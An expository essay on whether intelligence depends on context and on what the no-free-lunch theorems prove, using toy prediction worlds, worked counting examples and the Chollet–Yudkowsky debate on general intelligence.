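# Is intelligence relative to a context, and can broad experience make a specialised learner general?

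## What does it mean to say that intelligence depends on context?

Intelligence has dozens of definitions. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) summarised many of them as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't specify which environments count, how much each one counts, or how much help a system may have had from its makers, ancestors or tools. People who think that intelligence depends on context argue that the same system can be intelligent under one set of these choices and unintelligent under another. Others reply that some systems, especially humans, are clearly more capable than the rest across all environments.

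Two imaginary worlds illustrate much of the dispute. Each produces an endless string of 0s and 1s. In the repeat world, each symbol has a 90% chance of matching the one before it, while in the change world that chance is 10%. The rule "predict a repeat" is right 90% of the time in the repeat world and 10% in the change world, and the rule "predict a change" has the reverse scores. Each rule averages 50% over the two worlds, the same as tossing a coin.

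Suppose a system keeps count of how often each rule has been right and follows the one that is ahead, tossing a coin when they are tied. Its first guess is therefore a coin toss, but in either world it is right 82% of the time after seeing one step, 88% after three and 89% after five. No method could do better than 90%. This success depends on two assumptions, that the system is in one of these two worlds and that the world will stay as it is. If the repeat world turned into the change world after a thousand symbols, the system would have counted roughly 900 repeats and 100 changes. It would go on predicting repeats for about another thousand symbols, and be wrong nine times in ten. In a world that runs 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 for ever, the system is right only 25% of the time, worse than a coin toss, even though the sequence is perfectly regular. Repeats and changes alternate there, so whenever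 one of them leads the count, the other comes next, and the system is right only on half of its coin tosses.

### Terms

A *learner* is a system, living or artificial, that turns data into predictions or actions and improves with more data. The system that keeps count is a learner, but the two fixed rules are not, because their predictions never change. A learner's *experience* is the data it has received. Its *experience space* is the range of situations and tasks that could have supplied that experience, which here is every string the two worlds can produce.

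A *prior* is what a learner assumes before it sees data on the task, stated as a probability distribution where possible. A learner that follows the count is in effect using a prior of one half for each world. Each repeat then multiplies the odds on the repeat world by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), and each change divides them by nine. A learner that started at 999 to 1 against the repeat world would need to see four more repeats than changes before it favoured that world. A learner that gave the repeat world zero probability would never favour it, however many repeats it saw.

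An *inductive bias* is anything that makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well, and a prior is one form of it. The counting learner also has a bias that nobody wrote down as a probability. It stores only two totals and discards the order of events, so it cannot detect the 0, 0, 1, 1 pattern. Some such bias is unavoidable. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) takes this to be the central message of the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove something like the 50% result for all possible problems at once. He regards the assumptions that humans are born with as the source of their ability to learn rather than a defect in it.

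A *task distribution* is the weight or frequency given to each possible problem when someone trains or judges a learner. Weighting the two worlds equally was a choice. If the repeat world instead gets three quarters of the weight, "predict a repeat" averages 70% and "predict a change" averages 30%.

A *specialised* learner does well only on a limited family of tasks, because of its design or its experience. The counting learner is broader than either fixed rule, but it is still a specialist because it does well in only two worlds. *General intelligence* is the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, and the term is vague unless we specify the range. Legg and Hutter use *universal intelligence* to mean ability across all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate. Their example of a specialist is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov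 in 1997. Their measure ranks it below a very simple program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. The simple program ranks higher because it detects at least some regularities in almost every environment, while Deep Blue detects none outside chess.

Authors use these words differently. Chollet reserves "generality" for the range of tasks within human experience and "universality" for any task that could practically arise in our universe. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say humans do not have it, but Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disagrees.

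### Simplicity as the length of a program

A measure that covers every computable environment has to weight infinitely many of them, and it usually gives simpler ones more weight. Simplicity is defined using *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print a given string. A *universal computer* is a machine that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A string of a thousand zeros has a very short program, which just prints 0 a thousand times. A thousand coin flips almost never have a program much shorter than a plain list of the results. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have such a program. Strings from the repeat world lie in between. Their symbols rarely change, so a program can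 record where the changes occur, which shortens a typical thousand symbols to about 470 bits plus a short decoder.

The exact Kolmogorov complexity of a string depends on which universal computer is used to measure it, called the *reference machine*. Switching to another machine adds at most the length of a program that translates between the two, and that length is the same for every string. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so in practice people approximate it. Legg and Hutter use it to weight environments, halving an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description. This weighting is still a task distribution that somebody has to choose.

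### Which tasks count

People make three separate claims when they call intelligence relative to context. The first is that performance depends on which tasks count. The second is that a fair comparison of learners must account for their priors and experience. The third is that ability depends on body, tools and culture. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

The claim about tasks is the easiest to prove. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines the generality of a system A with a resource budget B as its expected score, E[Π(τ, A; B)], where Π is the score on one task τ and tasks are drawn from a probability distribution μ. Whether A counts as general depends on μ. To see why, consider a system that does well on one task and badly on another, with the pass mark set between the two scores. The system passes if μ puts all the weight on the first task and fails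 if μ puts it all on the second. "Predict a repeat", with a pass mark of 50%, is an example.

The result is correct but rather weak, since hardly anyone would call success at a single task general. Majumdar also concludes that an arbitrarily small shift in the task distribution can stop a system from counting as general. The proof does not show this, because the shift it uses moves more weight than the failure rate the definition tolerates. If a system may fail on 5% of tasks by weight, and currently fails on almost none, then about 5% of the weight has to move onto tasks it cannot do before it stops qualifying. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only if the system was already at the limit.

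An average can also hide what people mean by "general". *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) likewise defines generality as expected performance over a probability measure on tasks. By that definition, "predict a repeat" and a tossed coin are equally general, because each averages 50% across the two worlds. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) instead calls an agent general if it has similar success over a wide range of tasks, whether that success is high or low. This definition separates breadth from ability, so the coin is perfectly general but not very able, and even a system that fails at everything is perfectly general. Thetossed coin therefore counts as more general than "predict a repeat". The distinction also matters for testing because, as Hernández-Orallo points out, a system can raise its average on a large set of tasks by specialising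 in some of them, without improving on the rest.

The choice of weights matters more in some cases than in others. After five steps of experience, the counting learner beats "predict a repeat" unless the repeat world carries more than 99% of the weight. Adding the 0, 0, 1, 1 world, where the fixed rule scores 50% and the learner 25%, can reverse that order, but if the other two worlds are weighted equally, the new one needs a little over three fifths of the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take a similar view of real systems in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They hold that general intelligence is a matter of degree and that nobody can weight all possible goals and environments into a single scale without being arbitrary. They still grant that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible metric. Some comparisons may therefore be safe even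 if no such scale exists.

### What the learner started with

Suppose two systems both score 90% over a long run in the repeat world. One system's programmer wrote in the rule "predict a repeat", while the other system began with no preference and worked out the rule. Only the second system has learned anything, even though their scores are practically the same.

Chollet argues more generally that developers with unlimited priors or unlimited training data can give a system as much skill as they like. An example is a table that stores past situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by giving the response to the most similar stored one. With enough examples, the table will master any video game, but it will be no better than before at anything unlike its examples. For the same reason, playing chess well is poor evidence of general ability in a machine built to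 play it, though it is good evidence in a human, since nobody is born knowing the game. On this view, a fair comparison has to control for what each system began with and how much practice it had.

Legg and Hutter come close to this when they discuss whether a child is as intelligent as an adult. They write that coping with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that solving it in the very long run may only require trying a vast number of possibilities. They identify intelligence with how quickly a system adapts. Yet their formula adds up the rewards a system earns and deducts nothing for what its designers put in, so the two approaches can rank the same pair of systems differently.

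Controlling for priors is difficult because it requires deciding when the learner's history begins. If the developmental research that Chollet relies on is right, human infants are born with expectations about objects, other agents, small numbers and space, which evolved over a very long time. These expectations are priors for the infant but closer to experience for the lineage. The same difficulty arises with machines, where the result depends on whether the engineer counts as part of the system.

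### What surrounds the learner

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue that intelligence belongs to an agent in a context, rather than to the agent alone. The context may include surroundings, other agents, language and technology. Their main cases are three men with Alzheimer's disease. The first uses a notebook of directions to find his way around Manhattan efficiently. The second has no notebook but eventually reaches a museum, because even a crude search works on a regular street grid. The third is in the woods, has lost his phone, and cannot get back to his car. They also compare a master toolmaker of the Stone Age with a man of the year 3000 who pushes buttons in an automated factory. The button pusher makes far better tools with far less effort, but could not cope in the toolmaker's world. They conclude that comparing intelligence across contexts is ill-posed.

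Barack and Jaegle raise a good objection to their own view. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide is part of the plant, so why should the notebook be part of what is intelligent? They answer that what is intelligent includes things specific to a type of task, but not things needed for every type, such as oxygen for a human. They admit that this test will not settle every case. It also seems to exclude too much. Language helps with an enormous range of human tasks, so the test would tend to exclude it, although they list it among the parts of a context.

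Most of the examples fit a more modest reading, which treats the surroundings as part of the task, so that they are one more way in which performance depends on the task. Finding the museum with a notebook and finding it without one can count as two tasks, just as a mathematics exam with a calculator is a different task from the same exam without one.

It is harder to say whether intelligence depends on context when the learner can make its own tools. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that it is, because humans fly faster than a peregrine falcon and dive deeper than a sperm whale in machines they designed, though their ancestors did neither. Chilson and Schwitzgebel list the deep sea among the places that would quickly defeat almost all human plans. Both are right, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point applies to people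 without a submarine. People can still dispute how much of the submarine to credit to a versatile mind and how much to the centuries of metallurgy and engineering which that mind inherited.

### Two open questions

Is any ranking of learners free of context? In the two worlds, the counting learner leads under nearly every weighting, but this ranking covers only those two worlds, which somebody chose.

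The other question is whether broad experience makes a specialised learner general or only makes it look general. If a learner that can form habits has experienced only the repeat world, it will probably end up with the fixed rule. If the same learner is given strings from both worlds, it may end up scoring close to 90% in each. A tester who knows only those two worlds cannot tell whether the learner has acquired a way of working out what kind of world it is in, or just two habits and a switch between them. Strings of the 0, 0, 1, 1 kind would help the tester distinguish these possibilities, as long as the learner had never met one. Once the learner's experience includes those strings, the tester needs another kind that it has not met.

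## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

In the two worlds described earlier, each fixed rule averages 50%, while the learner that keeps count does far better. This is possible because those two worlds are only a small part of what could happen. The no-free-lunch theorems cover every possible problem, and across all of them keeping count averages 50%, as does every other method. David Wolpert published the first of these theorems in the 1990s and credited the name to the computer scientist David Haussler. Later authors changed the assumptions, and some versions involve no average over problems.

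### Three breakfasts

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal every morning. Before eating, they predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), using only the results from previous days. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction rule needs a guess for each of seven situations: no days so far, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN. Each guess can be T or N, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible rules.

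Each of the 128 rules has an error of 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in another three and 1 in the last. A rule's pattern of right and wrong guesses is different in every history, because on the first day that two histories differ, the rule makes the same guess in both and is right in only one. There are eight histories and eight possible patterns, so each pattern occurs once. Three of the patterns contain exactly one mistake, so the error is 1/3 in three histories, and the other counts follow in the same way. "Expect the same as yesterday", "expect the opposite of yesterday" and "always expect tasty oats" therefore do equally well.

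If all eight histories are equally likely, the average error of every rule is 1/2. This is a strong assumption, equivalent to tossing a fair coin each morning to decide whether the oats are tasty. The average is still 1/2 if a rule gives probabilities instead of definite guesses and its error is the probability it gave to the wrong outcome. Cautious forecasts only reduce the number of histories with very low or very high error.

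### Learning from labelled examples

Wolpert's original theorem is about *classification*, in which a learner receives some cases with their labels and has to label new ones. Suppose bowls of oats differ in temperature, colour and smell, with two possibilities for each. That makes eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them tasty or not. A learner receives the labels of six kinds and must label the other two. Four of the 256 labellings agree with its data, one for each way of labelling the remaining two kinds. Whatever the learner answers, it is completely right under one of the four, half right under two and completely wrong under one. Its average error over the four is 1/2, and the same holds for any six labels it might have received.

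In the general theorem, labels can also depend on chance, so that the same kind of bowl might be tasty on 70% of mornings. A problem is then a probability distribution D over pairs of a case and a label. Sterkenburg and Grünwald write the result as

E[L_{D∖S}(A(S))] = 1/2.

Here S is a sample of labelled cases drawn from D, A(S) is the classifier that algorithm A produces from the sample, and L_{D∖S} is the probability that this classifier mislabels a case outside the sample. E averages over samples and over all problems D, giving every possible labelling equal weight. The equation holds for every algorithm and every sample size smaller than the number of possible cases. In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, Schaffer (1994) described the result as a conservation law: good performance in some learning situations must be offset by equally bad performance in others.

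The theorem holds because equal weight on all labellings makes the labels independent of one another. The labels a learner has received then carry no information about the ones it hasn't. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this by counting. Suppose there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner knows the labels of m inputs. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ labellings fit the data. For any other input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those labellings give each possible label.

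In their example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner knows that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to say where 0 goes. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits the data and sends 0 to 9, although most people would say 0. In total, 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion, and the same number of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible outputs. A learner whose prior gives every function the same probability will therefore give each output a probability of 1/19, as it did before it had any data.

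Statisticians often advise choosing from a small family of functions, because a good fit within a small family is less likely to be luck. In this example, that advice gives no reason to prefer the family of straight lines to the family of cubics that share the odd cubic's first two coefficients, because each contains 361 functions.

Natural selection has the same difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each have one of these functions built in and die if they give the wrong output for the day's input. If the first generation contains every function in equal numbers, one creature in nineteen survives the first day. After three days of selection, the survival rate on the fourth is still one in nineteen. Experience of earlier problems doesn't help either if every sequence of problems counts equally. They treat each complete function as a single output and the problem's position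 in the sequence as the input, and the same count then shows that every function is equally likely to come next, however many problems a learner has already solved.

The figure of 1/2 also depends on how the learner is scored. The test must leave out cases that were in the sample, because a learner can get those right by memorising them. If tested on all eight kinds of bowl, a learner that remembers six mislabels only one on average. Every mistake must also carry the same penalty. Suppose instead that the labels are 0 and 1 and the penalty is the squared distance from the right label. Answering 0 or 1 then gives an average penalty of 1/2, while always answering 1/2 gives a penalty of only 1/4, even though it ignores the data.

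By contrast, the theorem holds however often each kind of case comes up, as long as the labels are uniform. Critics have focused on that condition. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (Rao et al., 1995) argues that Schaffer's law is true but relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

### Searching for the best option

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar theorem about search. The aim in search is to find a point with a good value, such as a short delivery route, by trying points one at a time. There is a finite set X of points and a finite set Y of values, and a problem is a function f that gives each point a value. An algorithm chooses the next point on the basis of the points it has tried and the values it found there. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

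Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where d is any list of values that an algorithm might find in its first m tries and the sum runs over all possible functions. Since the two algorithms find every list equally often, any score calculated from the list has the same average for both.

Wolpert and Macready prove this by induction on the number of tries, but there is a shorter argument for algorithms that don't use chance. For any such algorithm, a list of the m values it found determines which points it tried, because each choice depends only on what it had found before. A function produces that list if it has those values at those m points, whatever its values elsewhere. So |Y|^(|X| − m) functions produce the list, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of points and possible values, whichever algorithm is used. With four points and the values 0 and 1, for example, there are sixteen functions,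 and every algorithm finds a 1 within two tries on twelve of them, whether it moves towards higher values, towards lower values or at random.

The theorem also covers algorithms that make random choices, but not methods that exploit a problem's internal structure instead of relying only on the values at the points they try. Wolpert and Macready count only the number of different points tried, so their measure ignores computing time and repeat visits to the same point.

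Two algorithms with the same average performance can still differ in how much they win or lose by on individual functions. Wolpert and Macready construct an example with two algorithms, a scoring rule, and a problem with three inputs and three possible values. The first algorithm beats the second by two points on one function and never loses by two points. The second wins by one point more often, which makes the averages equal. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid heavy defeats would have a reason to choose the first.

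### Performance as a match between algorithm and problems

The theorem for search is a special case of a formula that holds for any task distribution. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, considers this formula more important than the result for the uniform case. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that algorithm A gets a score φ is

P(φ | A) = Σ_f P(f) · D_A(f).

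P(f) is the probability that f is the problem at hand, and D_A(f) is the probability that A gets the score φ on f. Each gives a list with one number per problem. The first list describes only the world, and the second describes only the algorithm. The *inner product* of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and it is large when the big entries of one list line up with the big entries of the other. "Predict a repeat" scored 70% when the repeat world had three quarters of the weight. That score is an inner product of this kind, with average scores in place of D_A(f): 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

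When P(f) is uniform, the formula averages the algorithm's own list, and the theorem shows that this average is the same for every algorithm. Algorithms differ only in which functions they score well on. An algorithm that does better than average on one set of functions must therefore do worse than average on all the others taken together. It need not do worse on each of them, and the differences may be very small. McDermott (2019) points out in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* that most functions have no structure, and that on these a typical algorithm does about as well as random search.

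A similar formula for learning from examples combines the probability that the learner settles on hypothesis h after receiving data d, the probability that f is the truth given d, and the loss from believing h when f is true. A learner does well if the hypotheses it favours after seeing the data are close to the ones that are likely to be true.

Wolpert doesn't claim that real problems are uniformly distributed, but he denies that their non-uniformity is enough to justify a particular algorithm. He supports this with a theorem that averages over all possible distributions P(f) instead of over functions. By symmetry, every function still gets the same weight, so all algorithms again perform equally well on average. The theorem gives all distributions equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only moves the original assumption of uniformity from functions to distributions.

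### The exact condition for equality in search

All search algorithms can perform equally over a set that leaves out some functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, when every function in a set has equal weight, this happens if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. For example, take the four functions on four points that have the value 1 at one point and 0 at the others. Shuffling the values can only change which point has the 1, so the result is always one of the four.

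*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why closure is enough. The values found so far may show how many of each value are left, but every arrangement of them among the untried points remains equally likely. Someone looking for the single 1 knows that it exists but has no reason to try one point before another, and will need 2.5 tries on average whatever the order. In general, the average is (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) tries, where n is the number of best points, so finding a single best point among 999,999 takes 500,000 tries on average.

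If we remove the function that has its 1 at the fourth point, the set is no longer closed, and the order in which an algorithm tries the points matters. An algorithm that tries the fourth point last needs two tries on average, while one that tries it first needs three.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended the condition to functions with unequal probabilities. All algorithms perform equally if and only if any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability. To see why this is necessary, suppose that g is a shuffled version of f but has a different probability. One algorithm visits all the points in a fixed order, and another visits them in an order chosen so that it finds on g the same list of values that the first finds on f. If that list scores 1 and every other list scores 0, the first algorithm scores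 1 only on f and the second only on g. Their expected scores are therefore the probabilities of f and g, which differ.

Closed sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* counts them by first grouping together all functions that are shuffled versions of each other. A closed set consists of one or more whole groups. With three inputs and two possible outputs, there are eight functions, which fall into four groups according to how many 1s they have. That gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 closed sets, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets of functions. With eight inputs, as in the oats example, there are nine groups and 511 closed sets, out of about 10⁷⁷ non-empty sets.

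This count doesn't show that the theorem rarely applies because, as McDermott says, nobody chooses problems by drawing a set of functions at random. Every particular set is equally improbable under such a draw, including the set of problems that someone wants to solve. Igel and Toussaint also give a more convincing argument, based on the structure of real problems. On a map, for example, neighbouring places rarely differ in height by as much as the highest and lowest places do. Shuffling the heights could put the highest and lowest places side by side, so a set of maps without such cliffs is not closed under permutation. On such a set, some algorithm must beat another by some measure. The theorem doesn't show which algorithm is better or by how much, and Igel and Toussaint call the result a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

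Some methods can predict better than others even when the set of functions is closed under permutation. On the four functions with a single 1, a learner that has seen one point and guesses 0 for the other three has an average error of 1/4, whereas one that guesses 1 has an average error of 3/4. Knowing that 1s are rare helps with predicting values, even though it doesn't help with finding the 1.

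### Versions without an average over problems

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves a version that puts no weights on problems. For any algorithm that learns a two-label classification, and any sample size up to half the number of possible cases, there is a distribution of cases and labels on which some classifier makes no mistakes but the algorithm has at least a 1 in 7 chance of producing a classifier with an error of at least 1/8. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof.

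The argument starts from the result for the uniform case. For a sample of size m, take 2m equally likely cases and consider every way of labelling them. The sample contains at most half the cases. On the others, the learner's error averaged over all labellings is 1/2, so its average error over all 2m cases is at least 1/4. At least one labelling must therefore give an expected error of 1/4 or more. Suppose that under this labelling the error exceeds 1/8 with probability p. The error is at most 1, so its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. For this bound to reach 1/4, p must be at least 1/7. The uniform average is used only in the proof, to show that a bad labelling exists.

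An algorithm that ignores its data and always gives the correct labelling makes no errors on that same distribution. The problem was therefore learnable, though not by the algorithm in question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this is the part of the no-free-lunch results worth keeping: no algorithm that works from data alone does well on every problem where some such algorithm does. This is weaker than the claim that all algorithms are equal. It also depends on data being scarce, because a learner that memorises will do well on any finite set of cases once it has seen nearly all of them.

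*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) considers a learner that receives an endless string of 0s and 1s and predicts each symbol before it arrives. The learner succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. From then on, the string matches the learner's predictions, so the finite part before that point determines the rest. Finite strings are *countable*, meaning they can be put in a numbered list, but infinite strings are *uncountable*, meaning there are too many for any such list. Every learner therefore succeeds on countably many infinite strings and fails on uncountably many.

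Belot also shows that every learner has an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite prediction and succeeds on none of the same strings. Yet some learners are strictly better than others. Given any learner and a list of further strings, one can build a second learner that switches between two strategies after each mistake: copying the original learner, and following the first string on the list that fits the data so far. The new learner succeeds on everything the original did and on every string on the list. This can be repeated forever, so there is always a better learner. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had earlier shown that there is no cleverest learning machine, since for any machine one can construct a regularity that defeats it. One way is to make every symbol the opposite of what the machine predicts. The string 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 does this to the learner that keeps count, except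 when the count is tied.

Allowing occasional mistakes helps less than one might expect. Suppose a learner succeeds whenever its share of wrong predictions shrinks to zero. It now succeeds on uncountably many strings, but these still form a *meagre* set. Belot explains the idea with a game in which two players take turns to add any number of symbols to a string, and the second player tries to keep the result out of the set. The set is meagre if the second player has a strategy that always wins. Here the second player can win by adding as many symbols as the string already has, each the opposite of what the learner predicts. After each such turn, at least half of the predictions so far have been wrong, so the share of mistakes can't shrink to zero.

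Belot proves similar results for learners that forecast probabilities, which is a more suitable task in the repeat and change worlds, where no learner can avoid mistakes. A forecaster succeeds if its probabilities for the next symbol approach the true ones, and the sources on which any given forecaster succeeds again form a meagre set. When both the learner and the strings must be computable, he uses a computable version of meagreness. None of these results requires a task distribution, but they depend on a particular notion of size, and a meagre set need not be improbable. For example, the strings in which the share of 1s settles at one half form a meagre set, but a fair coin produces such a string with probability 1.

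### Choosing the method that did worst

People often choose between learning methods by *cross-validation*. They hold back part of the data, train each method on the rest, and test it on the part they held back. After repeating this with different parts, they keep the method with the fewest errors. *Anti-cross-validation* follows the same steps but keeps the method with the most errors. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that the classification theorem applies to both.

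Once the list of candidate methods is fixed, cross-validation and anti-cross-validation are both rules that turn data into predictions, so their average errors on new cases are equal under the uniform distribution. Wolpert concludes that anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation on as many problems as it does worse, if one weights each difference by its size. He admits that it is difficult to produce a problem on which anti-cross-validation does better.

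Suppose there are two candidates, "always tasty" and "never tasty", and that six of eight kinds of bowl have been tried and were not tasty. Cross-validation chooses "never tasty" and anti-cross-validation chooses "always tasty". Averaged over the four possible labellings of the last two kinds, each is right half the time. Now assume instead that each kind of bowl has the same unknown chance of being tasty, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. After six failures, the probability that the next kind is tasty is 1/8, so cross-validation is right seven times in eight and anti-cross-validation once in eight. The data and the candidates are unchanged, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

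Scientists use cross-validation on far more varied problems than this, and Wolpert says that nobody has written down the assumption that would justify it in general. An assumption about the problems alone may not be enough. Wolpert and Macready also consider someone who runs two search algorithms for a while and then continues with one of them. On any fixed problem, averaged over all pairs of algorithms, continuing with the one that has done better so far works no better than continuing with the one that has done worse. A justification must therefore also include an assumption about how the candidate algorithms relate to the problem. Wolpert suggests that cross-validation might have an advantage like the one in the example of two search algorithms on three points, where it sometimes wins by a certain margin but never loses by that margin, but he has no proof.

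## Do these theorems rule out general intelligence?

Several researchers have argued that the no-free-lunch theorems make general intelligence impossible. They reason that a general intelligence would have to do better than every other method of learning or problem-solving across all possible problems, and that no method does. If they are right, every intelligent system is a specialist.

François Chollet argued this way in a November 2017 essay called "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", later retitled "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one, and so on. Chollet wrote that the theorem shows "for a fact" that there is no general intelligence, and that intelligence can be understood only in relation to a specific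 problem. Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject any definition of artificial general intelligence that covers every computable task. Blake Richards of McGill University said in an interview that an AI that is literally good at anything is mathematically impossible. But he added that the proof concerns all possible tasks, which is a very different set from the tasks people care about. For the tasks people care about, he had an intuition but no proof, and he accepted that at least human-level breadth is possible because humans have it.

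The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about what a general intelligence would have to do. As Goldfeder and colleagues state the theorem, no single method works best for every problem. That is true, but a learner can do well on many tasks without being the best at any of them. Chollet's version requires a general intelligence to beat chance across all possible problems. No learner can do that if every problem counts equally, but few people who talk about general intelligence mean to count them equally. Legg and Hutter's measure, which Goldfeder and colleagues call infeasible, gives simpler environments more weight, so the theorem about equal weights does not apply to it.

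### A ladder of predictors

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in the blog post *Quickies* (December 2017), said that Chollet's citing the theorem to show the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He described the theorem as the trivial statement that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds, and that some predictors do well in far more of the orderly worlds than others do.

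His example is a series of flips of a coin that may be biased. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50%, and after four heads and no tails it gives tails a probability of 1/6. Laplace's rule gives the right forecast for someone who thinks that the coin has a fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely.

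We can compare the two by *code length*. Each flip adds −log₂ p bits to a predictor's code length, where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so a forecast of 50% adds one bit and a confident mistake adds many. The total is within a bit or two of the length of the shortest message that could record the flips using those forecasts. Always answering 50% totals exactly 1,000 bits for 1,000 flips, whatever the outcomes. The table gives the expected code lengths of the other predictors.

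| Source of the 1,000 flips | Fixed 73% rule | Laplace's rule | Laplace's rule plus patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with 73% heads | 841 | 846 | 847 |
| Fair coin | 1,172 | 1,004 | 1,005 |
| Coin with 7% heads | 1,789 | 371 | 372 |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 1,410 | 924 | 7 |

The fixed rule uses about 4 fewer bits than Laplace's rule on the coin it was made for, but more than 1,400 extra bits on the coin with 7% heads. On each of the three coins, Laplace's rule uses at most about 5 bits more than the expected total for a predictor that knew the bias.

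Yudkowsky's next rung is a human, who can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule only learns that a third of the flips are heads. The last column shows a simple predictor with some of this human ability. It gives half of its prior to Laplace's rule and spreads the other half over repeating patterns, first equally over pattern lengths from 1 to 10 and then equally over the patterns of each length. Because Laplace's rule has half of the prior, this predictor never needs more than one bit more than Laplace's rule does. It needs only 7 bits for a sequence on which Laplace's rule needs 924. It would also quickly learn the string 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which the learner that keeps count failed to learn. Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction at the top of the ladder. It is a predictor that no computer can run and that can learn any sequence with a short enough program.

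None of this contradicts the no-free-lunch theorems. No predictor has an average loss below 1,000 bits over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the constant forecast of 50% achieves that average. Laplace's rule does worse than the constant forecast on about 99% of strings, but never by more than 5 bits, and it can save hundreds of bits on the rest. To save 100 bits on a string, a predictor must give it 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the constant forecast does, so it can do this for at most one string in 2¹⁰⁰. If the world often produces strings from that tiny minority, a predictor can save many bits on them while losing only a few on other strings.

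The premium is small only because the predictors output probabilities. If they had to output only heads or tails, each would be wrong every time in one history, just as each breakfast rule is.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to distinguish a strong prior from an inability to learn. Suppose Laplace's rule starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. On the coin with 7% heads, it needs about 530 bits to encode a thousand flips, compared with 371 without those imagined flips and 1,789 for the fixed rule. After the thousand flips it still gives heads a probability of about 13%, but its estimate is moving towards 7%. A learner can therefore look specialised at first because of its prior and still be able to learn something else.

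### Knowing that the world is orderly is not enough

Wolpert's rejoinder is that an orderly world does not by itself favour any particular algorithm, because its order may suit a different one.

Suppose a dealer shuffles 500 red and 500 black cards and turns them over one at a time. This source is far from uniform, since it never produces an unbalanced string. The best predictor assigns a higher probability to whichever colour has come up less often so far, and its total log loss is 995 bits. Always assigning 50% to each colour gives a loss of 1,000 bits. Laplace's rule assigns a higher probability to the colour that has come up more often, and its loss is 1,005 bits.

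Wolpert says the same about attempts to refute the theorems by appealing to short programs. These attempts assume a prior that favours short programs and then prove that some algorithms do better under that prior, which is consistent with the theorems. He puts the burden of proof on the person who uses an algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the burden is his, because nobody has given a reason to think that any objective distribution generates learning problems, let alone a uniform one.

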